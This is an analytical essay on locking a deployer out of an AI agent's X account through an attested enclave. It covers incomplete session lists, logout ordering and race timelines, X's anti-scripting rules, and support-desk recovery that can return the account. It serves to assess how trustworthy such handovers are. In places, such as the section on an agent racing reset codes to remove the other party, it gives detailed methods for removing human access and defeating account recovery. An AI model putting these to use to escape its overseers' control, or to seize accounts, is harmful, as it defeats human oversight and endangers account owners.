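| Type of browser or operating system | 17 | 3 |
| Version number or device model | 38 | 14 |
| Permanent identifier, such as a serial number | 2 | 2 |

In the tests, X's session list showed three open sessions when there were two, and two other logs, "Account access history" and "Logged-in devices and apps", wrongly stayed empty. X may have corrected this since, but a builder shouldn't assume so.

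The study covered websites in the Chrome browser but no mobile apps. The researchers also missed at least one page, another log of account activity that opens from a small "Details" link at the bottom of Gmail. They noticed the link after finishing the study. A builder writing the enclave's script could easily miss it too.

### Which errors matter to an enclave

This research began with people who feared that a partner was reading their accounts. Daffalla, Bohuk and colleagues (2023) analyzed 28 transcripts from a clinic for survivors of intimate partner violence for *Account Security Interfaces*, the study's forerunner. They also tested Google, Facebook, Apple and WhatsApp. On all four, an intruder could either hide a login or make it look as if it came from another device, such as the victim's own.

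A survivor needs to know whose phone is on the list, because signing out an abuser's phone may provoke the abuser. An enclave's own session is the only one that should exist, so the enclave can end all the others without knowing who opened them. Disguising a session therefore gains the deployer little, as long as the enclave can recognize its own. The result for 41 of 61 sites, though alarming for survivors, matters less for a handover.

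Missing entries are a bigger problem. The software company Unity listed one session when it should have listed five. Microsoft's "Recent Activity" log recorded logins to its account management site, but not to Outlook.com or the other affiliated sites in the study. An enclave could have checked that log every day without learning that the deployer was reading the agent's Outlook mail.

Extra entries also cause problems. Slack's log showed 20 logins instead of five. A cautious builder might program the enclave to issue an attestation quote only once the session list shows just the enclave's own session. That rule could block an honest handover on X, given the session list the researchers found there. Relaxing the rule to allow one unexplained entry might leave the deployer's laptop logged in.

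Platforms may not fix these problems soon. Bhattacharya and colleagues drafted 58 reports for the companies and received 25 responses beyond an acknowledgment. Most of the companies that responded classified the reports as not applicable or out of scope, often because the intruder would need to have had access to the account already. A deployer always starts with that access, so a security team that reasons this way would dismiss the handover problem too.

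### What the lists leave out by design

Some omissions are deliberate. OpenAI's *Managing active sessions in ChatGPT* explains that its session list doesn't show:

- sessions in other companies' apps;
- connected apps;
- "Sign in with ChatGPT" sessions used only for other companies' services;
- sessions of Codex CLI, a coding tool that runs in a terminal.

One entry for a browser can also represent sessions in several OpenAI products. Accounts linked to an organization's single sign-on system don't have the list.

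Anthropic only recently added a list of active sessions to its Claude service. Before that, users could not see which sessions were active, according to Anthropic's *Managing your active sessions*. Users manage tokens for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, on a separate settings page (Anthropic, *How do I log out of all active sessions*).

Google's *See devices with account access* describes a page listing current logins and those from the last few weeks. Devices that have signed out stay on the page with a label, so a program has to read the label instead of counting entries. Several sessions under one device name may come from one device or several. Google advises signing out of every session with that name to rule out another device, and an enclave should do the same.

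A program therefore needs a checklist of pages for each platform. On X, Bhattacharya and colleagues found the session information under "Apps and Sessions", while "Security" led to the password and two-factor settings. Reaching a log took an average of 3.34 clicks across the sites, and six at Google, Facebook and Instagram. A redesign can break a script at any of those clicks. If the program can't find a page, it should record a failed check, because treating the page as empty would hide whatever was on it.

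### Ending every session, listed or not

Bhattacharya and colleagues didn't test whether logout buttons work. A wrong list is poor evidence that the enclave can't end a session, because the code that displays sessions and the code that ends them may work differently. Let $A$ be the set of sessions that the platform still accepts, and $L$ the set on the list. A program that removes the listed sessions one at a time leaves

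$$A \setminus L$$

which contains every open session missing from the list. A command that ends all sessions can avoid this gap, because the platform can apply it to every session whether or not the list displayed it. OpenAI recommends its "Log out of all sessions" command when an entry has no status or stays visible after a logout, so the company itself treats the command as a remedy for a faulty list.

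The command can still miss sessions. OpenAI's list covers only those "known through session management", and the help page doesn't specify whether the command reaches any others. Auth0 warns that revoking a session listed on its dashboard doesn't automatically remove the sessions of extensions, although those are short-lived.

A builder shouldn't rely on the password change to log out other devices either. Krause and colleagues found that only 8 of 96 websites automatically logged them out of all devices after a password change. Sudhodanan and Paverd's results suggest a much higher proportion. The difference seems too large to come from the choice of websites alone, and the two teams may have counted different things. In either case, sending the command to log out all devices takes the program very little effort.

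The program then needs evidence that the command worked. A page reporting success is weak evidence, and a list showing only the enclave's session is slightly better. A more direct test uses a session that the enclave opens for the purpose:

1. The program logs in from a second browser and saves that session's cookie.
2. It sends the command to end all other sessions from the first browser.
3. It makes a request with the saved cookie and records whether the platform refuses it.

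The program has to test the old cookie by sending a request with it, because a browser can appear logged out while the server still accepts a copy. Google acknowledges in *Cookies that keep working after logout* that its servers can accept old cookies for some time after logout, usually on its less sensitive services. If the first request succeeds, the program should wait and try again.

A refusal proves that the command ended one browser session. It is also good evidence that the other sessions ended if X rejects every session created before a certain time. But X may instead delete session records one by one and miss some, and an outsider can't tell which method it uses. This test would have missed Twitter's 2022 bug, which closed browser sessions properly but left some phone apps logged in. The deployer could hand over a phone session for testing, but a dishonest deployer could keep another.

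### The order of steps

A deployer who is still logged in can add access paths while the enclave removes them. The deployer also knows when to act, because they start the program. If they also run the machine, they can delay its network traffic to gain time.

Suppose the program makes its last check of a page at time $t_c$, and the deployer loses the ability to change settings at time $t_s$. The program will miss anything the deployer adds to that page between the two, a period of

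$$\max(0,\ t_s - t_c)$$

The program can reduce this to zero by making its last check of every page after $t_s$. If it doesn't, the following timeline shows what can happen on the example account. The deployer has a laptop logged in to X, a scheduling app, a personal account with admin rights, and the agent's Gmail account.

| Time | Enclave | Deployer |
|---|---|---|
| 12:00 | Disconnects the scheduling app and sees that no apps remain | Reconnects it from the laptop |
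| 12:02 | Removes the personal account as admin | Invites it again and accepts |
| 12:04 | Changes the X password and ends all other sessions | Loses the laptop session |
| 12:05 | Opens Gmail's settings | Requests a reset code from X and reads it in Gmail |
| 12:06 | Changes the Gmail password | Chooses a new X password |

The deployer has regained the account even though every step the enclave took succeeded. If X asks for a second factor, the deployer can use their own phone, because the program hasn't removed it from the account. Even without resetting the password, they could post through the scheduling app or as an admin.

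X similarly tells people with a compromised account to change the password first, then make sure the mailbox is secure, then revoke unfamiliar apps. This order is reasonable when the intruder is a stranger who probably can't read the owner's mail, but the deployer can read it. Requesting a reset code is also easy, since attackers may need only a public username to trigger X's reset emails, according to eSecurity Planet's *X Users Are Getting Flooded With Password Reset Emails After X Money* (2026).

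A safer order closes the mailbox first and ends the X sessions twice:

1. Change the mailbox password, end its other sessions, replace its recovery details and delete forwarding rules.
2. Change the X password and end all other X sessions.
3. Check that X still has the right email address, which the deployer could have changed from the laptop during the first step.
4. Set up the enclave's own authenticator secret, then remove the phone number, passkeys and linked logins, and invalidate old backup codes.
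5. End all other X sessions again.
6. Remove delegates and connected apps.
7. Wait for slow logouts to take effect, then read every page again.
8. Issue the attestation quote if nothing has changed, or go back to the second step if something has.

The second logout is necessary because the first one doesn't stop the deployer from logging in again. Until the program unlinks the Google account in step 4, the deployer can use that account to open a new session, which may survive the unlinking. On the example account, $t_s$ therefore falls at step 5 at the earliest.

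The first logout is still worth doing. Without it, the deployer could use the logged-in laptop to restore the phone number as soon as the program deleted it. After the logout, the deployer has to log in again by one of the remaining methods, which the program is removing.

TEE_HEE's published flow correctly secures the mailbox before doing anything on X, which is the most important part. But it doesn't read the pages a second time, so if X's password change failed to log out the laptop, the program could miss an app that the deployer reconnected after the first reading.

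### Why one check isn't enough

The program should repeat its checks for as long as it reports that the deployer is locked out. Even if the account's pages show no remaining path, the deployer may still have one and could use it to add others. Some paths can also open later without a login, for example when someone confirms a pending change of email address or accepts a delegate invitation.

Repeated checks of a session list can miss short visits, because some lists, such as Adobe's, show only sessions that are still open. On such a platform, a deployer with a hidden path could log in at 3:10, publish a post and log out at 3:20. A program that checked the list at 3:00 and 4:00 would see nothing unusual.

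Login notices help only a little. In the study by Bhattacharya and colleagues, 37 sites sent notices, but 30 of them didn't send one for every login. An unexpected reset email is also a weak warning if any stranger who knows the agent's username can trigger one.

The program can also compare its own record of what it has posted with the account's public timeline. If the timeline shows a post that isn't in the record, somebody else has access. TEE_HEE posted every 30 minutes and could have made this comparison each time. The method detects only public activity, so it wouldn't catch a deployer who reads private messages. It would also miss a post that the deployer publishes and deletes before the next comparison.

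Each check should produce a new attestation quote with the time and result in its free field. Followers could then see how recent the evidence is, and they would know from a missing quote that the checks had stopped.

### When the platform stops the script

The procedure works only if the platform lets the program finish. X's *Automation rules*, updated in April 2026, forbid "scripting the X website" and warn that doing so may lead to permanent suspension. Both TEE_HEE and Marlin's service change the account's settings by operating a browser, so a builder who followed either published method today would risk having the agent's account suspended. X permits automation through its API, but the API doesn't let a program disconnect other companies' apps or do much of the other clearing.

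X has also been tightening its technical checks. In November 2025, Dwayne Cubbins reported for the technology site PiunikaWeb that X had extended its checks on unofficial apps from logins to password resets. In February 2026, according to PiunikaWeb, X's product lead Nikita Bier warned that the company might suspend an account if no human was tapping on the screen. Microsoft likewise planned to add behavior-based detection of automated abuse to password resets for its business accounts, starting in August 2026.

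In the forum post *Grok Bot X login lock, limit not lifting*, the user dreams1 reported that X had limited logins from the computer an AI agent was using, the day after the user reset the password. The user could still log in from their own phone and other devices. This is one person's account, but the same restriction during a handover would lock out the agent and leave its deployer with access.

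The harm from a block depends on when it happens. The table follows the safer order on the example account, assuming that X logs the enclave out and refuses its next login.

| Last step the enclave finished | What the deployer can still do |
|---|---|
| Securing the mailbox | Use the X account as before |
| Changing the X password and ending sessions | Log in with the linked Google account |
| Replacing the login factors and ending sessions again | Post through the scheduling app or as an admin |
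| Removing delegates and apps | Nothing the program knows of, but it hasn't rechecked the pages |

The case in the second row is the most dangerous for followers if the program issues its quote too early. Nous Research says the enclave generated TEE_HEE's quote right after the password reset. If X had blocked the program at that point, followers could have had a valid quote for an account that the agent couldn't enter but the deployer perhaps could. This could have happened without anyone stopping the machine or intending to deceive.

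Builders can't guarantee that the script will finish, but they can make a failure visible. The script should save each new password in encrypted storage before submitting it, so that a restart doesn't erase the only copy. If it can't complete the final check, it should publish a signed notice of the last step it finished. The deployer could block that notice by cutting off the machine's network, so followers who see no completed quote should assume that the deployer still has access.

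## Access that the platform can give back

An enclave can revoke only the access that a logged-in user can revoke. X runs the servers, so its staff can change an account without logging in to it, for example by resetting its two-factor authentication. A deployer who has lost every credential can therefore still ask X for the account back.

### The Fly.io incident

In 2025 a phisher took over the X account of Fly.io, a cloud hosting company. Fly.io described the attack in a blog post, *Kurt Got Got*, which sysdesign-wiki's *Fly.io — Kurt Got Got* (2025) dates to October 8. Kurt Mackey, the chief executive, received what looked like a warning from X about a programming joke a contractor had posted on the account. He took the password from the company's password manager and entered it on a fake login page.

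The phisher changed the account's email address, revoked all its tokens and set up new two-factor login. Several employees received an email about the new address. In *Your Twitter/X account got hacked*, a thread on Fly.io's forum, staff wrote that they had known about the takeover within 45 seconds. They quickly reset the password but couldn't remove the phisher, who used the account to promote a fake cryptocurrency giveaway and apparently deleted all its old posts. X had to intervene to remove the phisher, and arranging that took about 15 hours. Fly.io considered that normal for a two-factor reset and had the account back the next morning.

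Fly.io doesn't explain how it could reset the password after the phisher had changed the email address. A phone number may still have been on file, or the old address may still have given some control over the account. The game platform Rec Room, for example, lets users reverse an email change through the old address for 30 days, according to its *Self-Recovery Steps for Unauthorized Email Changes*.

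In a handover, the enclave is in the phisher's position and the deployer is in Fly.io's. It is encouraging for a builder that a new password wasn't enough to evict someone who held the second factor. But X still returned the account to its earlier owner, even though the phisher had done much of what TEE_HEE's program does.

X's staff might find it hard to tell a handover from a theft. In both cases somebody logs in from an unfamiliar machine, replaces the email address and disconnects the apps. Thieves usually reveal themselves by posting scams, so an agent that posts as usual would look less suspicious. But the account's records would still support a deployer who falsely reported a theft.

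X doesn't always help. In *My X Account @SolarEnergyMaps Was Hacked and Locked by an Authenticator App* (2025), the owner of another account describes how an intruder changed its email address and added an authenticator app. After ten days and several support requests, the owner had heard nothing from X. Two cases can't show how often X returns accounts, or whether a company with its own security team gets faster service.

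### What X accepts as proof

After a handover, the deployer still has plenty of evidence that they opened the account. They may have the original email address, the old phone number, receipts for anything they bought from X, and their own identity documents. They also know details such as when they signed up. The enclave can't reach most of this because it isn't stored in the account.

According to X's *Help with email address access*, the company can't help anyone who has access to neither the account's email address nor its verified phone number. On its own, that rule would shut out a deployer once the enclave has taken over the mailbox and deleted the number. But X also asks people who file a support ticket to verify a phone number. If that number was "previously associated with the account", X will review the request and may restore the number so that the person can get in.

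The deployer's SIM card may therefore still be useful after the enclave has deleted the number. X promises only a review and doesn't explain there what the reviewer looks for. If the enclave is still logged in, it could at least notice the result, because the number should reappear in the settings. X also turns back on the option that lets people find the account by its phone number.

The original email address also matters. X tells people locked out of a compromised account to use the address they associated with it, and to give the username and the date they last had access. The deployer knows that date because it is the day they started the enclave. Marlin's method is safer here than TEE_HEE's because it takes over the mailbox already on file, while TEE_HEE's switches to a different mailbox and may leave the deployer with the original. X doesn't specify whether it accepts a former address,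 but it would have to accept one to help many victims, because thieves often change the address.

ChainPatrol's *How to Recover a Compromised X Account (2025)* advises victims to upload a government ID, business cards or screenshots with X's form. This advice comes from a security vendor, and X may give such documents little weight.

### How support desks decide

In *We've Disabled MFA for You*, Amft, Krause and colleagues (2023) studied what happens when users lose their second factor. They first read the help pages of 1,303 websites that offer two-factor login. 491 sites told users to contact support, 321 gave no public information about recovery, and only one stated that recovery was impossible.

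The researchers then opened accounts on 71 websites, turned on two-factor login and waited a week. They tried to log in without the second factor or any backup code. Where a site offered no automatic way in, they told support that they had lost a backpack containing their phone and wallet. They regained 37 accounts (52%) and lost 30. The other four sites hadn't replied by the time the researchers submitted the paper.

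Mailbox access was enough for 26 of the 37 recovered accounts. This figure doesn't apply to a deployer, because the researchers still had the mailbox and the password, and a deployer has neither after a good handover. But the researchers lost 13 accounts because they refused to send documents such as ID cards or bank receipts, which a deployer might be willing to send. Ten other sites accepted knowledge about the account, such as its creation date, the owner's address or the usual login location, all of which a deployer would know.

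Support desks also handled barely used accounts inconsistently. Some let the researchers back in because there was little to protect, while others refused because the researchers could open a new account. Only ten of the 71 sites insisted on the original second factor or the recovery method chosen in advance. An enclave would be safest on a platform like those ten.

Three sites turned off two-factor login after waiting 3 to 14 days, during which they emailed warnings to the account's address so that the real owner could object. An enclave that controls the mailbox could object, but only if its developers have programmed it to read such warnings. Neither TEE_HEE's nor Marlin's published steps include this.

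If the agent's mailbox is at its own domain, the domain registrar matters too, and careful support staff there can refuse to give back access. For *Domijn*, van Hove, van der Ham-de Vos and van Rijswijk-Deij (2026) registered domains with ten popular sellers of Dutch web addresses. They called four helpdesks, pretending that a password reset email hadn't arrived, and gave only the domain and the owner's name and email address. All four attempts failed. Two helpdesks wanted a copy of an ID card, one wanted a customer number, and one told the caller to ring back from the phone number on file.

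A deployer who had registered the domain could supply the ID card and the customer number, and could pass the phone check if the enclave hadn't changed the phone number. Strict identity checks protect an ordinary owner from impostors, but they work against an enclave because they help the helpdesk return the account to the deployer who opened it.

Other companies accept other kinds of proof. DigitalOcean asks for a government ID that matches the name on file (*How do I log in if I lose my two-factor authentication device?*). GitHub staff review requests backed by an SSH key or access token that the user set up earlier (*Recovering your account if you lose your 2FA credentials*).

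| Evidence the deployer may keep | Who accepts it | Can the enclave take it away? |
|---|---|---|
| Original email address | X, for reports of a compromised account | Yes, by taking over that mailbox |
| Old phone number | X, after a review | No |
| Identity documents | DigitalOcean and several Dutch registrars | No |
| Payment records | The largest registrar that van Hove and colleagues tested | No |
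| Creation date and usual location | Some sites that Amft and colleagues tested | No |
| Old SSH keys and access tokens | GitHub | Probably, by deleting them from the account |

A builder could reduce this evidence by having the enclave open the account itself, with a mailbox that no human has ever used. The deployer would then have no original email address or old login to cite. But if X required a phone number at sign-up, someone would have to supply one, and X's ban on scripting its website would already be an obstacle at that stage.

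### Staff tools

When support staff return an account, they use internal tools that override its settings. Some of the best public information about such tools comes from New York's Department of Financial Services, which investigated the July 2020 breach at Twitter. According to btw.media's report on the findings, authorized Twitter employees could see an account's email address, phone number and login IP address. They could also change the email address, reset the password and turn two-factor login on or off.

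The attackers phoned Twitter employees, claimed to be from the IT department and directed them to a fake login page. *Superintendent Linda Lacewell Announces Release* (Cooley, 2020) reports that four employees gave up their credentials. The attackers couldn't manage accounts with the first stolen login, so they used it to read internal documentation and choose better targets. They went after 130 accounts and posted from 45 of them, including those of Barack Obama and Elon Musk. The regulator found that the account management tools could be used to take over "any Twitter user's account", according to Law Street Media's *N.Y. Department of Financial Services Releases Report On High-Profile Twitter Hack*.

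Running code in an enclave would not have stopped the attackers, since they didn't need the account holder's password. X has since changed owners and may have restricted these tools, but the Fly.io incident suggests that X's staff can still reset a second factor.

For a handover, the platform's tools matter mainly because an employee might use them on the deployer's behalf. *Preventing Account Takeovers on Centralized Cryptocurrency Exchanges* (Mirani, Kaoudis and Sultanik, 2025) warns that a well-meaning employee may wrongly turn off two-factor login while handling a recovery request. *Achievement Unlocked* (2026), a study of crime against video game players, describes at least two cases in which thieves posing as the account owner tricked support staff into changing account details.

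### Suspension and legal orders

X can also shut everyone out of an account. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes to terms of service, quotes a clause that lets X suspend or terminate an account "at any time" if it reasonably believes the user has broken its rules. During a suspension, neither the agent nor the deployer can post, so at least nobody can impersonate the agent.

The appeal is more dangerous because X might restore the account to the deployer. X has a form for people who think it closed their account by mistake, and someone has to make the case. If X's staff wanted to deal with an identifiable person, the deployer would be the natural candidate. Any agent whose enclave has operated X's website by script could realistically be suspended.

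A platform can also restrict accounts whose users have done nothing wrong. During the 2020 breach, Twitter stopped many verified accounts from posting or changing their passwords, and most could post again about two and a half hours later. An enclave that had started a handover on one of those accounts might not have been able to finish it.

Some of Twitter's internal tools in 2020 also helped staff respond to legal requests, according to btw.media. A court with authority over X could presumably order it to remove an agent's post, disclose the agent's messages or transfer the account, regardless of what the enclave's code allows. A deployer might seek such an order by arguing that they still legally own the account. It is unclear how a court would weigh that argument against a public promise to give up control.

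### Slow, visible and dependent on consent

Supporters of the lockout can fairly say that the deployer can't get back in without the platform's help. A deployer with a laptop that is still logged in can post at once and in secret, whereas one who uses the support desk has to persuade X. But X might be persuaded, so the lockout doesn't guarantee that nobody but the agent can ever use the account.

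Recovery is often slow, as Fly.io's 15 hours and the waits of up to 14 days show. But four of the sites that Amft and colleagues tested restored access immediately, without asking questions. Automated support may make quick mistakes more common. *Meta's AI Support Bot Is Giving Hackers Access* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that Meta announced an AI support assistant for Facebook and Instagram in March 2026. A bug in Instagram's AI-assisted recovery system then sent password reset links to email addresses unconnected to the account. *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked* (Whittaker, 2026) reports that the attacks began around April 17 and continued until early June, and that Meta notified at least 20,225 people.

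The bug affected only accounts without two-factor login. An enclave's account would have been safe if the enclave had its own authenticator secret, but vulnerable if the enclave had turned off two-factor login by deleting the phone number.

Platforms can also add recovery routes after a handover, and an attestation quote can't cover these in advance. Until September 2023, GitHub users who had lost their password and every second factor couldn't recover their accounts. GitHub's *New 2FA account recovery options via password reset flow* (2023) announced that they could now do so by verifying their email address and presenting an old SSH key, access token or device. A deployer's old SSH key, previously useless for recovery, would then have let them recover the account if they also had access to its mailbox.

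Whether anyone notices a recovery depends on the platform. An email about the new address alerted Fly.io to its account takeover, and an enclave that reads its mailbox might get the same warning. No registrar notified van Hove and colleagues of the attempts on their accounts. For *Lost & Found*, a talk at the Black Hat security conference, Rao, Sonkeri and colleagues (2025) tested automated recovery on 22 popular websites and found at least one security weakness on each. The weaknesses included missing alerts about changes to security settings.

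Rao and colleagues left out recovery by human staff, but they describe an attack that could follow it. On a site that doesn't ask for a second factor during recovery, two people who can both receive reset codes can keep changing the password until one removes the other's access. This could happen to an agent if support staff restored the deployer's phone number but left the enclave's mailbox in place. A program that watched for reset messages could respond in seconds, so it would have a good chance of removing the other party's access first.

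If the enclave loses the account, it can still publish a signed notice of the loss outside X, but followers who read only X might never find out.

### Login systems that outsiders can check

The other reply is that platforms could remove the problem themselves by running part of their login systems in attested enclaves, as Nous Research proposes. Its post gives no design, but one version might work as follows:

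1. X publishes the code that decides who may log in and who may change an account's email address, password or second factor.
2. X runs that code in an enclave that also holds the login records, and the hardware signs a quote for it.
3. The code lets an agent close its account to recovery by staff, or allow recovery only after a delay and an entry in a public log.
4. Followers check X's quote as well as the agent's.

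In the notation for encumbered keys, each member of X's staff would become another person $P$ for whom the rule $\Gamma$ can return 0. X's enclave could also give the agent a signed list of every session, token and phone number that the account accepts, so the agent wouldn't have to rely on incomplete settings pages.

X could still suspend the account or replace the code with a version that lets staff back in, although followers could see that the code had changed. If X stored posts outside the enclave, an employee might be able to add one without logging in as the agent. A court could order X to do any of these things.

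People also lose their credentials, so most platforms will want to keep some form of account recovery. *0xPass* (2026), a design for accounts based on cryptographic keys, still includes a reset after a careful identity check. *SoK* (2026), a review of key recovery that shares its short title with the earlier survey of web login, finds that backup methods meant to prevent permanent loss often create new opportunities for theft or collusion. An attested login system would show followers which recovery methods exist, but the platform would still have to choose them.

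Nous Research says that many large technology companies already run login systems this way for compliance and privacy, but it doesn't name any. No major platform appears to offer its users an attested login that staff can't override. X's help pages still send locked-out users to its support team. X has a good reason to keep its override, since Fly.io might never have recovered its account without one.
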